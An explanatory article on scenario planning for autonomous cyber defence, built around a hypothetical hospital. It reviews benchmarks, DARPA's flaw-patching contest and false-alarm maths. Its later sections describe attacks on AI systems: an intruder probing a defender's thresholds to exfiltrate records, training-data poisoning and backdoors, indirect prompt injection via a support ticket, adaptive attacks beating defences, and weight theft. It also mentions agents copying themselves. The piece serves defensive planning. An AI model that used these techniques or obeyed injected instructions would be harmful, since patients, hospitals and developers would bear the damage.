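# Scenario planning for autonomous cyber defence and the security of AI systems

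## What scenario planning, autonomous cyber defence and AI security mean

Scenario planning is a way of preparing for the future without predicting it. Planners write several accounts of how events could unfold over the coming years and check how well their plans would work in each one. For example, the British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) sets out five accounts of artificial intelligence (AI) in 2030, ranging from a slowdown to a sudden take-off, so that ministries can test policies against all of them.

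Security teams have long used software to detect intruders on a network. In autonomous cyber defence, the software also acts against the intruder without waiting for an order. AI security means protecting AI systems themselves, and it becomes part of cyber defence when the defender is an AI system.

A hypothetical hospital has a network that links patient records, laboratory equipment, scanners and intensive care monitors. Its software already detects suspicious activity, and the managers must decide whether it may also disconnect a machine on its own at night, when nobody from the security team is awake. Disconnecting a machine quickly could confine an attack to one computer, but doing so by mistake could cut a ward off from its patients' records.

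### Scenarios, forecasts, threat models and response plans

A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, which planners use to test plans rather than to predict. *Defining scenario* (2018) reports that scholars in the field admit to considerable confusion about the term. *The Current state of scenario development* (2007) traces the confusion to people treating story writing as the whole of scenario planning and calling any description of an alternative future a scenario. The hospital needs the narrower meaning, which Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios* defined decades ago as "a hypothetical sequence of events", because its managers have to see how one event could lead to another.

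In one possible scenario for the hospital, by 2029 criminals can rent AI tools that take an intruder from a stolen password to encrypted records in under ten minutes. Night staff cannot keep up, so hospitals across the region let software disconnect machines. Attackers then learn which signs trigger the software and fake them to shut down wards and extort money. In another scenario, attacks stay slow, and false alarms do more damage than intruders. Neither scenario includes a probability, and the Government Office for Science likewise does not assess the likelihood of its five futures.

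A forecast does come with a probability, such as a 15 percent chance that ransomware (malicious software that encrypts files and demands payment) will reach the hospital's records this year. That number would help the managers buy insurance, but not decide what to do if attackers changed their methods. In *Cyber Futures*, a paper for Canadian policymakers, Wilner (2020) similarly argues that an analyst who only extends past trends explores the expected future and leaves out the probable, possible and plausible ones around it. Wilner's examples have aged quickly. He classed AI that assists intelligence analysts as a probable future and AI that directs security operations as only a possible one. Six years later, the hospital's managers are considering a small version of the latter.

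A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they want and how they could get in. The hospital's threat model might name a criminal gang that wants patient records and enters through a supplier's account. An incident-response plan contains instructions for staff during an attack, such as whom to phone, which machines to unplug and how to switch a ward to paper. Scenarios can expose gaps in both documents. In the scenario with faked alarms, the threat model omits an attacker who uses the hospital's own defences against it, and the response plan has no procedure for reconnecting forty machines that were healthy.

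### Why probabilities are hard to come by

Under ordinary risk, a planner can list the possible outcomes, multiply the loss in each by its probability, and add up the results. Deep uncertainty exists when people do not know, or cannot agree on, the possible outcomes, their probabilities or the model that links actions to outcomes. A planner who lacks any of these cannot do the calculation. The Government Office for Science adds that more data will not resolve such uncertainty, which separates it from risk.

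Abbass, Bender and colleagues (2009), in *Computational Scenario-based Capability Planning*, explain that engineers who test a design under random noise usually average the results over many trials. They argue that averaging over scenarios is a mistake, because each result belongs to a different plausible future and is not noise around one true value. If automatic disconnection works well in one of the hospital's futures and closes intensive care in another, the average describes neither future. Planning only for the worst case, however, can overstate the resources that an organisation needs.

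Cyber defence has this kind of uncertainty partly because attackers, unlike storms, study defences and adapt to them. Abbass and colleagues note that planners also shape the future they plan for, and that a new military capability could provoke the threat it was meant to defeat. Similarly, once the hospital installs automatic disconnection, attackers have a reason to learn how to trigger it, and attack statistics from earlier years become less useful.

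Capabilities also change within months. The Government Office for Science cites measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, of the length of software tasks that leading models complete about half the time. That length rose from roughly 4 minutes to 12 hours in the three years or less to February 2026. Assumptions about attackers can therefore go out of date quickly, although the measurements cover one kind of task at partial reliability and do not show that AI can run a twelve-hour intrusion. The office developed its first set of scenarios in 2023, published them in April 2025 and replaced them in June 2026.

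Finally, there have been too few contests between AI-driven attackers and autonomous defenders to support statistics, unlike ransomware attacks on hospitals. *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023), a joint study by research centres at Georgetown University and the Alan Turing Institute, found no autonomous cyber defence system in operational use. AI agents have improved greatly in the three years since, but there are still few cases to count.

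Some of the hospital's future is predictable, however. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) separates uncertainties from "predetermined elements", which are events that have already happened but whose consequences have yet to unfold. In his example, anyone who knows that heavy monsoon rain has fallen on the upper Ganges also knows that the water will reach the cities downstream within days. The hospital's equivalent might be an expensive scanner whose maker has stopped issuing security updates. If the hospital cannot afford to replace it, every scenario will include that weakness.

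### From alerts to full autonomy

Hours before Russian troops entered Ukraine in February 2022, Russia launched HermeticWiper, a program that deletes essential software and leaves computers unusable. Lohn and colleagues recount that engineers analysed the code and published its signatures within hours. But detection alone did not protect the victims, and the program was still disabling computers in Ukraine a month later.

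Autonomous cyber defence is software that chooses and carries out defensive actions on a network without a person ordering each one. CSET's *Autonomous Cyber Defense*, the American edition of the same study, gives a fuller working definition: systems that harden computers in advance, manage networks and devices, detect threats, respond to intrusions and recover from them, all "without direct human tasking". Other definitions differ on the range of tasks, the boundaries, the authority to act and the role of people. A NATO research group, for instance, imagined stealthy agents that hunt and destroy enemy malware on the battlefield. CSET's definition covers only actions inside the defended network, which excludes counterattacks beyond it.

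Software can hold more or less authority, and four levels are enough to describe the hospital's choice.

| Level | What the software does | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Reports suspicious activity | An engineer receives a message and works out what to do |
| Recommendation | Proposes an action and waits | The engineer approves or refuses the disconnection of a laptop |
| Bounded autonomy | Acts alone within set limits and asks a person beyond them | The software disconnects office laptops but asks before it touches intensive care |
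| Full autonomy | Takes any authorised action without asking | The software may disconnect any machine, and staff review its actions afterwards |

In CSET's version of full autonomy, a system acts without requesting approval, but only within authorised bounds. Most of the people the researchers consulted regarded partial autonomy as a necessary step towards full autonomy.

The reason to move down the table is speed, since a defender that waits for approval at every step loses its advantage over a human team. The risk is the harm its errors could do. CSET lists temporarily stopping a service and permanently wiping a user's computer as risky actions, and notes that even human defenders rarely have full authority to act without further approval. It suggests a scale like the one for self-driving vehicles, with the level depending on how complex an action is and how much harm a mistake would do.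 The hospital can then choose different rows of the table for different parts of its network, such as a laptop in the billing office and a monitor beside a patient.

Speed matters less in some attacks than in others. Large files take time to copy, and automated attackers may go slowly to avoid detection, which leaves time for human judgement. But existing rules are poorly suited to attacks that move too fast for people to respond. Balsillie Papers' *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* argues that current regulation assumes a person is at the centre of each decision, and that this assumption fails for autonomous defence.

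### When the defender is also a target

An attack on an AI system is an attempt to steal, corrupt, deceive or take over an AI model or the software and data around it. Some attackers want the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what it can do, because anyone who copies them can run the model. Others tamper with the model's training data or feed it inputs that lead it to a wrong decision. Some try to take control of an AI system so they can use its access to other computers.

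An autonomous defender is vulnerable to all of these. CSET warns that skilful attackers can manipulate the inputs to AI systems to make them take the wrong decisions the attackers want. In the hospital, an intruder who controlled one unimportant computer could imitate the signs of an infection spreading through intensive care. The software would then disconnect the ward, which the intruder lacked the access to do directly. Attackers can gain more by deceiving the software when the managers give it more authority.

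The hospital also has no obviously safe place to keep its defender. If the software runs on the machines it protects, CSET expects adversaries could easily steal it and take it apart to learn how it works. A remote data centre would protect it better, but would give attackers more chances to interfere with messages between the defender and the hospital. Vyas, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the deployment of realistic autonomous cyber network defence*, describe the usual disadvantage of defenders, who must detect and counter every attack while an attacker needs to succeed only once. An AI defender may reduce that disadvantage, but it also needs protection itself, so a scenario about autonomous defence is incomplete if it leaves out attacks on AI.

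### From nuclear war to cyberspace

Most accounts, including SRI's *Scenario planning*, trace scenario planning to Herman Kahn, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US military during the Cold War. No two nuclear powers had ever fought a nuclear war, so Kahn had almost no cases to study. Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn* recounts how, in his book *On Thermonuclear War*, he imagined such wars, estimated the casualties and described how survivors would live and rebuild.

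The Hudson Institute, which Kahn later co-founded, defended this practice in *The Use of Scenarios*. It argued that scenarios could serve as artificial "case histories" where real ones were scarce, and that they forced analysts to deal with details they could avoid in abstract discussion. Critics complained that scenarios could be so unrealistic that they were misleading, and the institute replied that this was a fault of particular scenarios, not of the method. That reply is a little too convenient, because it means that no failed scenario can count against the practice.

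Pierre Wack, who brought scenarios to the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, judged his work by a harder test, which was whether managers changed their decisions. He was working for Shell's French subsidiary when he came across Kahn's approach. His team combined two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the future of France's oil regulations, into four scenarios. These were little help because they restated uncertainties everyone already knew about and led only to obvious and conflicting strategies.

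Shell adopted scenario planning experimentally in 1971, and in September 1972 Wack's group showed top management two families of scenarios. In the first, the oil supply was disrupted when a price agreement came up for renegotiation in 1975. The second assumed that enough oil would somehow be available, to show managers the assumptions behind their expansion plans. One version of the second required three miracles at once: exceptional discoveries in every oil region, producing countries willing to drain their reserves for consumers' benefit, and no war or accident that required spare capacity.

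Shell had foreseen the disruption, but it came earlier than the scenarios projected, in the autumn of 1973. Wack admits that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were really acting on the scenarios in the months after the presentations. Because he is describing his own work, that admission is perhaps the most credible part of his account. He concluded that scenarios had to change managers' picture of how the world works, and that a well-made document was not enough. A later history in Harvard Business Review (2013) also says that Shell's scenarios were never really about prediction.

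RAND applied scenarios to computer networks in 1995, in a series of exercises called "The Day After... in Cyberspace". Molander, Riddile and Wilson report in *Strategic Information Warfare* (1996) that more than 170 people took part between January and June. They included senior national security officials and executives from telecommunications and computer companies, according to Nextgov's *Geography no safeguard against information warfare* (1996). The scenario was a conflict around the year 2000 between Iran and the United States over Saudi Arabia, with attacks on information systems in both America and the Gulf. Participants first handled a developing crisis and then the aftermath of a major attack, before returning to the present to discuss what could prevent it.

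The exercises drew attention away from the distant battlefield and towards power, finance and air traffic systems at home. Molander, Riddile and Wilson (1996), in *Strategic War ... in Cyberspace*, add that participants took the danger more seriously the more they learned and debated. But the designers acknowledged that they had deliberately packed the more severe threats into one short period, and that there was no past experience to judge them against. The participants' alarm therefore shows that the scenario was persuasive, but it is weak evidence that the scenario was likely.

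### The steps of a scenario process

A modern scenario process begins with a decision that somebody has to make, such as whether the hospital's software may disconnect machines on its own. The planners list the factors that could change the decision and pick out the critical uncertainties, which are the factors that matter greatly and whose future state is unknown, such as how fast attacks move and how easily an attacker can fool the defender. They combine the possible states of these factors into a handful of scenarios, sometimes using morphological analysis to remove contradictory combinations. Next they test each available policy in every scenario. They may look for a robust policy, which gives acceptable results across many futures, or compare policies by their regret, the gap between a policy's result and the best available in that future. They also choose signposts, observable measures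 that show which future is approaching. The hospital might track the time between an intruder's entry and the first encrypted file. Finally, they revise the scenarios as the evidence behind them becomes outdated. When the Government Office for Science updated its scenarios in 2026, it kept most of the critical uncertainties from 2023 but rewrote all the evidence for them.

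## How autonomous defenders act and how they can fail

An autonomous defender repeats a cycle of four steps. It collects data from the network, estimates which machines an attacker controls, chooses an action and checks whether the action worked. A mistake at one step carries over into the next, so the managers of the hypothetical hospital need to understand the cycle before they write scenarios.

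### The defender's loop

Suppose that at two in the morning a computer in the hospital's billing office starts connecting to dozens of other machines. The defender first needs data that show this. *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, 2018), a NATO workshop report, divides the possible data into five groups: network traffic, event logs, hardware readings such as processor use, records of operating system activity, and information about the organisation's goals. The hospital needs the last group because network traffic doesn't show whether a patient depends on a machine.

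Next, the defender estimates what is going on. An intruder may control the billing computer by now, or the computer may be running a scheduled overnight backup. Most detection tools look for signatures, the known traces of earlier attacks, and can miss an attack that nobody has seen before. Other tools look for departures from normal behaviour and can catch new attacks, but Kott and colleagues warn that they tend to raise many false alarms. CSET contrasts this uncertainty with chess and Go, where players can see the whole board. In a network, some of the evidence is hidden and some may be false.

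The estimate also depends on memory. CSET describes a Microsoft study in which attacking agents found a password in one step and could not recall it in the next. A defender with the same weakness would forget what it had learned about the intruder in earlier steps.

The third step is to act. The defender could isolate the billing computer, patch the flaw that let the intruder in, reset the stolen password, set up a decoy machine to distract the intruder, or erase the computer and restore it from a clean copy. A decoy doesn't disrupt anyone's work, while restoring the computer takes it out of use and may destroy recent work. The NATO workshop's list also includes harsher measures, such as shutting down an entire system or destroying data.

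Finally, the defender has to find out whether the action worked, which can be hard. If the billing computer goes quiet, the intruder may have left or moved to another machine. The command may not even have run. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) found that a widely used simulator discards any command sent to an agent that is still busy with an earlier one, without reporting an error. Counting the commands in that agent's log would therefore overstate how many machines it restored.

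The NATO workshop also proposed an order for handling doubtful cases. The agent first looks for a pattern it already knows. If it finds no confident match, it applies machine learning to the current situation. It then asks a person, if one is reachable and there is time, and otherwise looks a few moves ahead and compares the likely results. If all else fails, it falls back on behaviour its designers fixed in advance. A separate check reviews the proposed action at each stage. The workshop did not choose a fallback, because none suits every mission. In the hospital, the right fallback might be to do nothing in intensive care but disconnect the machine in the billing office.

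### Rules, rewards and language models

*COHORT* (2026) distinguishes four kinds of defender by how they choose their actions. Scripted agents follow fixed instructions, and planning agents work out a sequence of actions from a model of the network. A third kind learns from rewards, and a fourth relies on a language model. Much of the current research is on these last two. Security companies often sell scripted "playbooks" as automation, but Ko (2020), in *Cyber Autonomy*, considers them well short of autonomy because programmers write every response in advance.

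In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions in a simulated network, receives a number as a reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards actions that earn more. A simple reward for the hospital would be:

**reward = a × (attacks stopped) − c × (hours that healthy machines spend offline)**

The designers choose the weights *a*, for each attack stopped, and *c*, for each hour a machine is offline. Imagine one policy that disconnects a machine at every alarm, which stops 5 attacks in a month and leaves machines offline for 200 hours. A second policy waits for another sign before disconnecting, and it stops 4 attacks with 20 hours offline. If *a* is 100 and *c* is 1, the second policy scores 380 points and the first scores 300. If the designers lower *c* to 0.1, the first policy scores 480 and the second 398. The agent will learn whichever policy the weights favour, even if no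 doctor would agree with those weights. The formula also treats an hour without a billing laptop like an hour without a heart monitor, so a real one would need separate weights for different machines.

In CSET's extreme example, an agent whose only goal is to keep malware off every system can succeed by turning every system off. The formula would reward this if *c* were zero. Human experts usually design the rewards, although *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) used a language model instead. Either way, the hospital still has to decide how much an hour without patient records matters.

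Trained agents are fast, but they are specific to the computer network they were trained on. CSET reported in 2023 that researchers did not yet know how to add or remove devices after training, because the shape of the agent's neural network fixed the set of devices before training began. A hospital that bought a new scanner might have to retrain its agent.

A defender built on a language model reads a written description of the network and replies with an action and a reason for it. It needs no training on the particular network, and staff can change its instructions in ordinary language. Its main drawback is that it is slow. In *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making* (2025), a fairly small language model needed about 3.7 seconds per response, even on a powerful processor, while an agent trained by reinforcement learning needed milliseconds.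 The delay adds up over thousands of decisions, though it would hardly matter if the alternative were waking an engineer.

Some researchers therefore combine the two approaches. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models into Lightweight Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) uses a language model as a teacher and transfers its defensive choices to a small, fast agent. The paper's simulated networks had 4 to 12 machines, far fewer than a hospital has.

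### What the CAGE challenges measure

Researchers compare defenders mainly through the CAGE challenges, public competitions organised by a defence research partnership of five allied countries. The competitions run on CybORG, a simulator from Australia's defence science agency. The second challenge, CAGE 2, had 13 computers and 158 possible defensive actions, compared with up to 361 legal moves on a turn in Go. The winning entry considered only 36 of those actions.

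Early autonomous defenders scored very well in simulation, but an average score can hide rare disasters. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a winning agent that lost an average of 8.09 points over 100 steps against its most damaging opponent. The penalty for a compromised operational server is 10 points per step, and the paper concludes that, on average, the attacker never took the server. But if the attacker held the server for 50 steps in 1 percent of the runs, the average loss would grow by only 5 points. *CybORG++* (2024) also found faults in the simulator: several defensive actions in CAGE 2 did not work as intended, only some kinds of attack reliably triggered the penalty, and the defender sometimes received no sign of a successful intrusion.

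In CAGE 4, which is more demanding, five agents share the defence of a headquarters, a contractor's network and two deployed military networks, and each sees only its own part. Simulated users work on the machines and occasionally fall for a phishing message. The team loses points when users cannot work or reach a service, and when the attacker completes a damaging action, so a score closer to zero is better. Rice and colleagues reran KEEP and H-MARL Expert, the two defenders that other researchers use as reference points, over 100 runs of 500 steps. They then replaced the standard attacker with one that takes control faster and spends more time doing damage.

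| Defender | Published score | Score in the rerun by Rice and colleagues | Score against the harsher attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −193.68 | −191.34 | −1,115.65 |
| H-MARL Expert | −129.53 | −131.34 | −842.76 |

The published scores hold up, but losses grow about sixfold when the attacker changes its priorities. Small differences in score between defenders also mean little. Because KEEP chooses partly at random, two identical copies differed by up to 14.9 points on the same set of runs. Only 4.65 points separated first and second place on the competition's leaderboard. The simulator also deducts one point for every order to restore a machine, a penalty that the published reward tables omit. This penalty accounts for 41.4 percent of KEEP's losses, so a buyer would be wrong to read the whole score as a measure of damage by attackers.

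*Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) used CAGE 4 to compare a team of KEEP agents with a team running on GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI. Across several kinds of attacker, the KEEP team scored an average of −493 and the language-model team −2,547. The language-model team also took about 104 times as long. Its agents sometimes misread warnings from their teammates, and against one attacker they scored worse than having no defender.

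This result is weak evidence of what language models can do now, because the test covered only two runs per setting, the model is several generations old, and the instructions did not explain the scoring. Castro and colleagues add that the score counts lost service but not an intruder who gains high privileges without disrupting anything. That criticism is fair, though lost service would also matter to a hospital.

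### Finding and patching flaws

A defender can also repair weaknesses before anyone attacks them. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, has held two competitions for systems that do this without human help. At the Cyber Grand Challenge in 2016, the systems repaired their own software and attacked their opponents' machines, mostly with techniques that people had specified. The AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, gave teams access to language models and had their systems work on real open-source software.

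*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the final in August 2025. Seven systems ran for about 143 hours with no human intervention and examined 53 software projects, most of which contained flaws the organisers had planted. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. The organisers gave more points for patches than for proofs that a flaw existed, and reduced the score for slow or inaccurate answers.

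According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent). They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and supplied 11 patches for such flaws. Submitting a patch took 45 minutes on average. At the semifinal a year earlier, systems had found 22 planted flaws (37 percent) and patched 15 (25 percent), according to DARPA (2024).

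The teams spent an average of about $152 per successful task, but not every successful task repairs a flaw. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts a task as successful if a system proves that a flaw exists, patches it, correctly judges a bug report, or links several of these results together. The teams spent $359,000 in all, or roughly $8,300 for each planted flaw they patched. A single user would pay less than that, since seven teams were working on the same flaws, but the average still depends heavily on what is counted.

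The ranking also reflected reliability as much as skill. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points against 219.4 for the runner-up, largely because the systems in second and third place stopped working partway through. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary fuzzing, which feeds a program altered inputs until one makes it crash, could find 34 of the 63 flaws alone in laboratory conditions. They also ran two simpler patching agents on the same flaws, and human reviewers rejected some patches that had passed every automatic check. In a hospital, such a patch could leave a flaw open that the records list as fixed.

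Cybersecurity Dive reports that the teams' systems found 83 more flaws between the final and the end of a follow-on programme in March 2026. But a patch for a hospital machine, even one produced in 45 minutes, still has to wait until someone has tested it and the ward can spare the machine. Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* reports that an official at ARPA-H, the US health research agency, said health care takes 491 days on average to patch a vulnerability, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors.

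### From the 2023 roadmap to 2026

In 2023, CSET and the Alan Turing Institute called autonomous cyber defence a long-term ambition, achievable only "years into the future". The agents of the time were very small. The winner of the CAGE 2 competition had about 21,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), compared with 8.2 million for the Go program AlphaGo.

Automated systems now find and repair flaws in real software, but defenders that learn how to respond to a live intruder are less advanced. Rice and colleagues know of none in production that learned its responses by reinforcement learning. Playbooks already isolate and reinstall machines in working networks without human approval. The hospital could therefore install automatic disconnection today, but the software would probably follow rules that people wrote.

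Researchers most lack evidence from realistic networks. *Automated Cyber Defence* (Vyas, Hannay and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a simulated network, which exists only as code that describes machines and their states, from an emulated one, which consists of virtual machines. Emulation is closer to reality, and *COHORT* replays attacks on emulated networks to strengthen them. But Rice and colleagues report that almost all the evidence for learned defenders still comes from simulators and small emulated networks, because nobody can train an agent against live intrusions on a network that people depend on. Good scores in these settings justify testing learned defenders further, but not putting one in charge of a hospital's network.

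### Shutting down a healthy service

Suppose the hospital's defender examines 100,000 harmless events and 10 attacks a day. It raises a false alarm for 1 percent of the harmless events and catches every attack. That gives 1,000 false alarms and 10 correct ones:

**share of alarms that are real = 10 ÷ (10 + 1,000) ≈ 1 percent**

A 1 percent false-alarm rate means that 1 percent of harmless events trigger an alarm. Because harmless events outnumber attacks by 10,000 to 1 here, there are about 100 false alarms for every attack, and about 99 percent of alarms are wrong.

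If each alarm disconnects a machine for half an hour, the false alarms cause 500 machine-hours of downtime a day, with an average of about 21 healthy machines offline at any moment. Because the defender would still be stopping every attack, a monthly report that counted only stopped attacks would show a perfect record.

In practice, alarms would also come in clusters. A faulty update could make every monitor in intensive care look infected within a minute, and the defensive software would disconnect them all at once. Nurses would lose the central display and have to check each patient at the bedside. Laboratory staff would phone in results, and surgeons would postpone operations. Ko notes that software in critical services has complex dependencies and that operators cannot simply switch it off. Reconnecting the monitors might therefore not restore everything that relied on them.

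The managers could demand a lower false-alarm rate. At 0.01 percent, the defender would raise 10 false alarms a day, and half of its alarms would be real. They could also require a second sign before any disconnection. If that sign appears in 1 percent of harmless events and 90 percent of attacks, false alarms would also fall to 10 a day, but the defender would miss one attack a day. This calculation assumes that the two signs are independent, but the faulty update could easily produce both.

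Simulated defenders make many needless repairs too. Only 45.6 percent of KEEP's recoveries were correct by its own criterion. Rice and colleagues wrote a simple set of rules that was correct 65.2 percent of the time but scored about 333 points lower than KEEP, almost entirely because it ordered so many restorations and lost points for each one. The managers should therefore ask how often a defender acts as well as how often it is right.

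### Deception by an attacker

An intruder could fake an infection to trigger such a shutdown, but tricking the defender into doing nothing may be more profitable. An intruder who controls a computer at the reception desk could send small bursts of traffic and note which ones lead to a disconnection. After a few nights, the intruder would know roughly how much traffic the defender allows and could copy patient records at a rate just below that limit. If the defender keeps learning from the hospital's traffic, it may gradually come to treat the copying as normal. The logs would then contain no alarm, and the hospital would learn of the theft from a ransom note.

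The NATO workshop discussed a similar problem, in which a group of robots guards a resource while an enemy probes the area. The robots can stay silent to keep their position secret, respond with minimal force, or respond with full force. A defender that always responds with full force gives the attacker the most information. The workshop called for basic research into how an agent could judge what response is reasonable.

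Attackers could also exploit the messages defenders send each other. In the tests by Castro and colleagues, each agent could broadcast only eight bits per step, and five of those bits showed which parts of the network seemed to be the source of an attack. Changing one of those five bits would be enough to mark a healthy part as a source. The language-model agents sometimes misattributed these messages even though nobody had tampered with them.

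### Harmful interaction between automated systems

Several automated systems in a hospital can each work as designed and still cause a failure together. For example, the defender might isolate a records server that it wrongly flags as suspicious. Other software then moves the server's work to a backup, and a traffic monitor detects the surge and slows the backup's connections. The defender treats the slow responses as a sign of attack and isolates the backup too. Doctors lose access to patient records, although no attacker was involved.

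Kott and colleagues describe a version with network gateways, the devices that pass traffic between networks. Each gateway may learn to reduce its performance when traffic from one source surges, which is sensible for a single device. But in an emergency traffic rises everywhere, and all the gateways slow down just when people need them most. Workshop participants suggested giving agents different kinds of logic, since people avoid some of these failures by reacting differently from one another. They also mentioned running three versions of an agent and letting the majority decide, but this helps only if the three do not share a mistake.

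Rice and colleagues measured a simpler conflict by adding an automatic supervisor that sent corrections to the defending agents. The simulator discarded corrections that arrived while an agent was busy. When the supervisor waited until an agent was free, scores improved by 25.3 points for KEEP and 27.6 for H-MARL Expert. Against the harsher attacker, the gains were 172.7 and 316.3 points. The supervisor was a script, so the experiment does not show how well a human would do. But an engineer's order to reconnect a ward could also be discarded if it reached a busy agent.

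### Actions that reach another network

CSET's definition excludes counterattacks, which Ko calls "hack-back", but it can be hard to tell where the defended network ends. The hospital, for example, rents servers from a cloud company, and the makers of its scanners maintain the machines over permanent connections.

A purely defensive action can therefore do harm elsewhere. Suppose an intruder's traffic passes through a hijacked server at the cloud company. The defender blocks the company's whole range of addresses, which the regional ambulance service also uses to send messages. The hospital's network is now safer, but ambulance crews can no longer send patient details ahead.

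In a more serious case, the defender sends out a program that finds and deletes malware. The program follows the infection through a maintenance connection to a scanner manufacturer in another country and deletes files there. The manufacturer's security team sees code from a foreign hospital altering its machines and cannot tell that the hospital meant no harm. If the manufacturer also supplies that country's armed forces, its government may suspect a deliberate attack and retaliate before anyone at the hospital knows what happened.

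Kott and colleagues cite Stuxnet, a self-copying program that spread beyond the specific target its makers built it for. They advise against relying on software boundaries to contain an agent. Yet the workshop's list of useful abilities for an agent includes copying itself to survive an attack, which would make containment harder.

It would be hard to decide afterwards who was responsible. The hospital chose the settings, a company wrote the software, and an intruder triggered the response. The manufacturer has lost its files and may have to sue in a foreign court to recover the cost. CSET expects cases in which it is unclear who is at fault or how to assess the damage, and notes that a defender operating beyond its own network raises further legal problems.

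## How AI systems are attacked, and how they have become intruders

The intruder at the reception desk, who tests how much traffic the hospital's defender will tolerate, manipulates only what the defender observes. Other attackers could corrupt the defender's training data, steal its weights or tamper with the software around it. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) define terms for such attacks in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They sort attacks by the stage of a model's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They also separate predictive AI, which classifies or scores its inputs, from generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The hospital could have both kinds, with a detector that labels files as safe or dangerous and a language-model assistant that reads alerts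 and proposes responses.

Scenarios need the same precision. If a scenario states only that criminals "compromise the AI", managers cannot tell whether to prepare for one wrong decision tonight or for a model that has been faulty for a year.

### Poisoned training data

In a poisoning attack, an attacker changes the data a model learns from. The attacker doesn't have to enter the hospital's network, because it can be enough to place material where a developer will collect it, such as on a public website or in a shared data set. The resulting model may be worse at everything, or it may have a backdoor, a hidden fault that stays inactive until a chosen signal appears. A detector with a backdoor could pass every ordinary test and then label one gang's malware as safe.

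In October 2025, the AI developer Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 documents in the training data were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. A common assumption had been that attackers needed to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. If that share were 1 document in 100,000, an attacker would have to plant 10,000 documents among a billion. The backdoor they tested only made the models produce gibberish, and the leading models are much larger, so planting a subtler fault in one of those may take more documents.

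A scenario writer should leave open when the poisoning happened and whether the hospital can ever prove it. Replacing the model might not help, since the new one may learn from the same data.

### Misleading inputs

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that a model misjudges it. The attacker needs a way to submit inputs, and either some knowledge of the model or enough attempts to learn by trial and error. Each success causes one wrong decision, such as the hospital's detector letting a malicious file through.

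Prompt injection works because language models cannot reliably separate instructions they should follow from text they should only read. In the direct form, a user types the misleading instruction. In the indirect form, someone hides it in a web page, email or document that the model will process later. For example, the hospital's assistant might read a supplier's support ticket that contains an instruction to reconnect an isolated machine. The attacker only has to get text in front of the assistant, and what the attacker gains depends on what the assistant is allowed to do. An assistant that only writes summaries will produce a bad summary, while one that can reconnect machines may let the intruder back into the network.

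Published defences have performed poorly in later tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 of them against attackers who adapted to each defence. The original papers had mostly reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but the adaptive attacks beat most of the 12 defences more than 90 percent of the time. A real attacker may get fewer attempts than a researcher does, but the defenders in CAGE 4 also did much worse once the attacker changed.

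The scenario writer should therefore leave open the success rate and the number of attempts an attacker gets before someone notices. The writer can fix the assistant's permissions, because the hospital chooses them.

### Stolen weights

RAND describes a model's weights as a developer's "crown jewels" because they are the product of its investment in data, algorithms and computing power. To steal them, an attacker needs access to the computers that store or run them, perhaps through an employee or a supplier. The thief can then use the model without the developer's monitoring and retrain it to stop refusing requests, and the developer can't withdraw the copy. In the hospital's case, a thief could rehearse attacks on a copy of the defender without setting off any alarms.

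The usual scale for protection against such theft comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues wrote for RAND in 2024. According to Irregular's summary of the study, which has the same title, the researchers identified 38 distinct ways to attack and estimated how feasible each would be for different classes of attacker, from opportunistic criminals to state operations with very large resources. The study defines five security levels by the attackers that each should usually stop.

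| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading cyber powers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable cyber powers |

The scale measures protection against attackers, so a developer could drop a level without changing its defences if AI gave a criminal gang abilities that only a state agency has today.

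Judging where developers stand now is harder than defining the levels. RAND has since extended the framework to algorithmic insights, the research knowledge behind a model, listing 44 ways to attack them and defining five matching levels. It says most leading developers "might already be implementing" the measures that the lower levels require. This is a cautious guess rather than an audit, so outsiders have to rely on incidents and what companies choose to disclose. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI #192* that testers reached Anthropic's internal Slack, a workplace chat service, through flaws in other companies' software. A developer that guards its weights well could still leak its insights this way.

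Stealing a model leaves the original file in place, so the owner may not notice the theft. Scenario writers should therefore leave open who has a copy, how long they have had it and whether the stolen model is still good enough to matter.

### Tools and suppliers

An AI system also depends on software packages, data sets and models that other people publish. In a supply-chain attack, someone corrupts one of these components and lets its users install it. This can reach many organisations at once, but the attacker must hold a position that others trust or convincingly imitate one.

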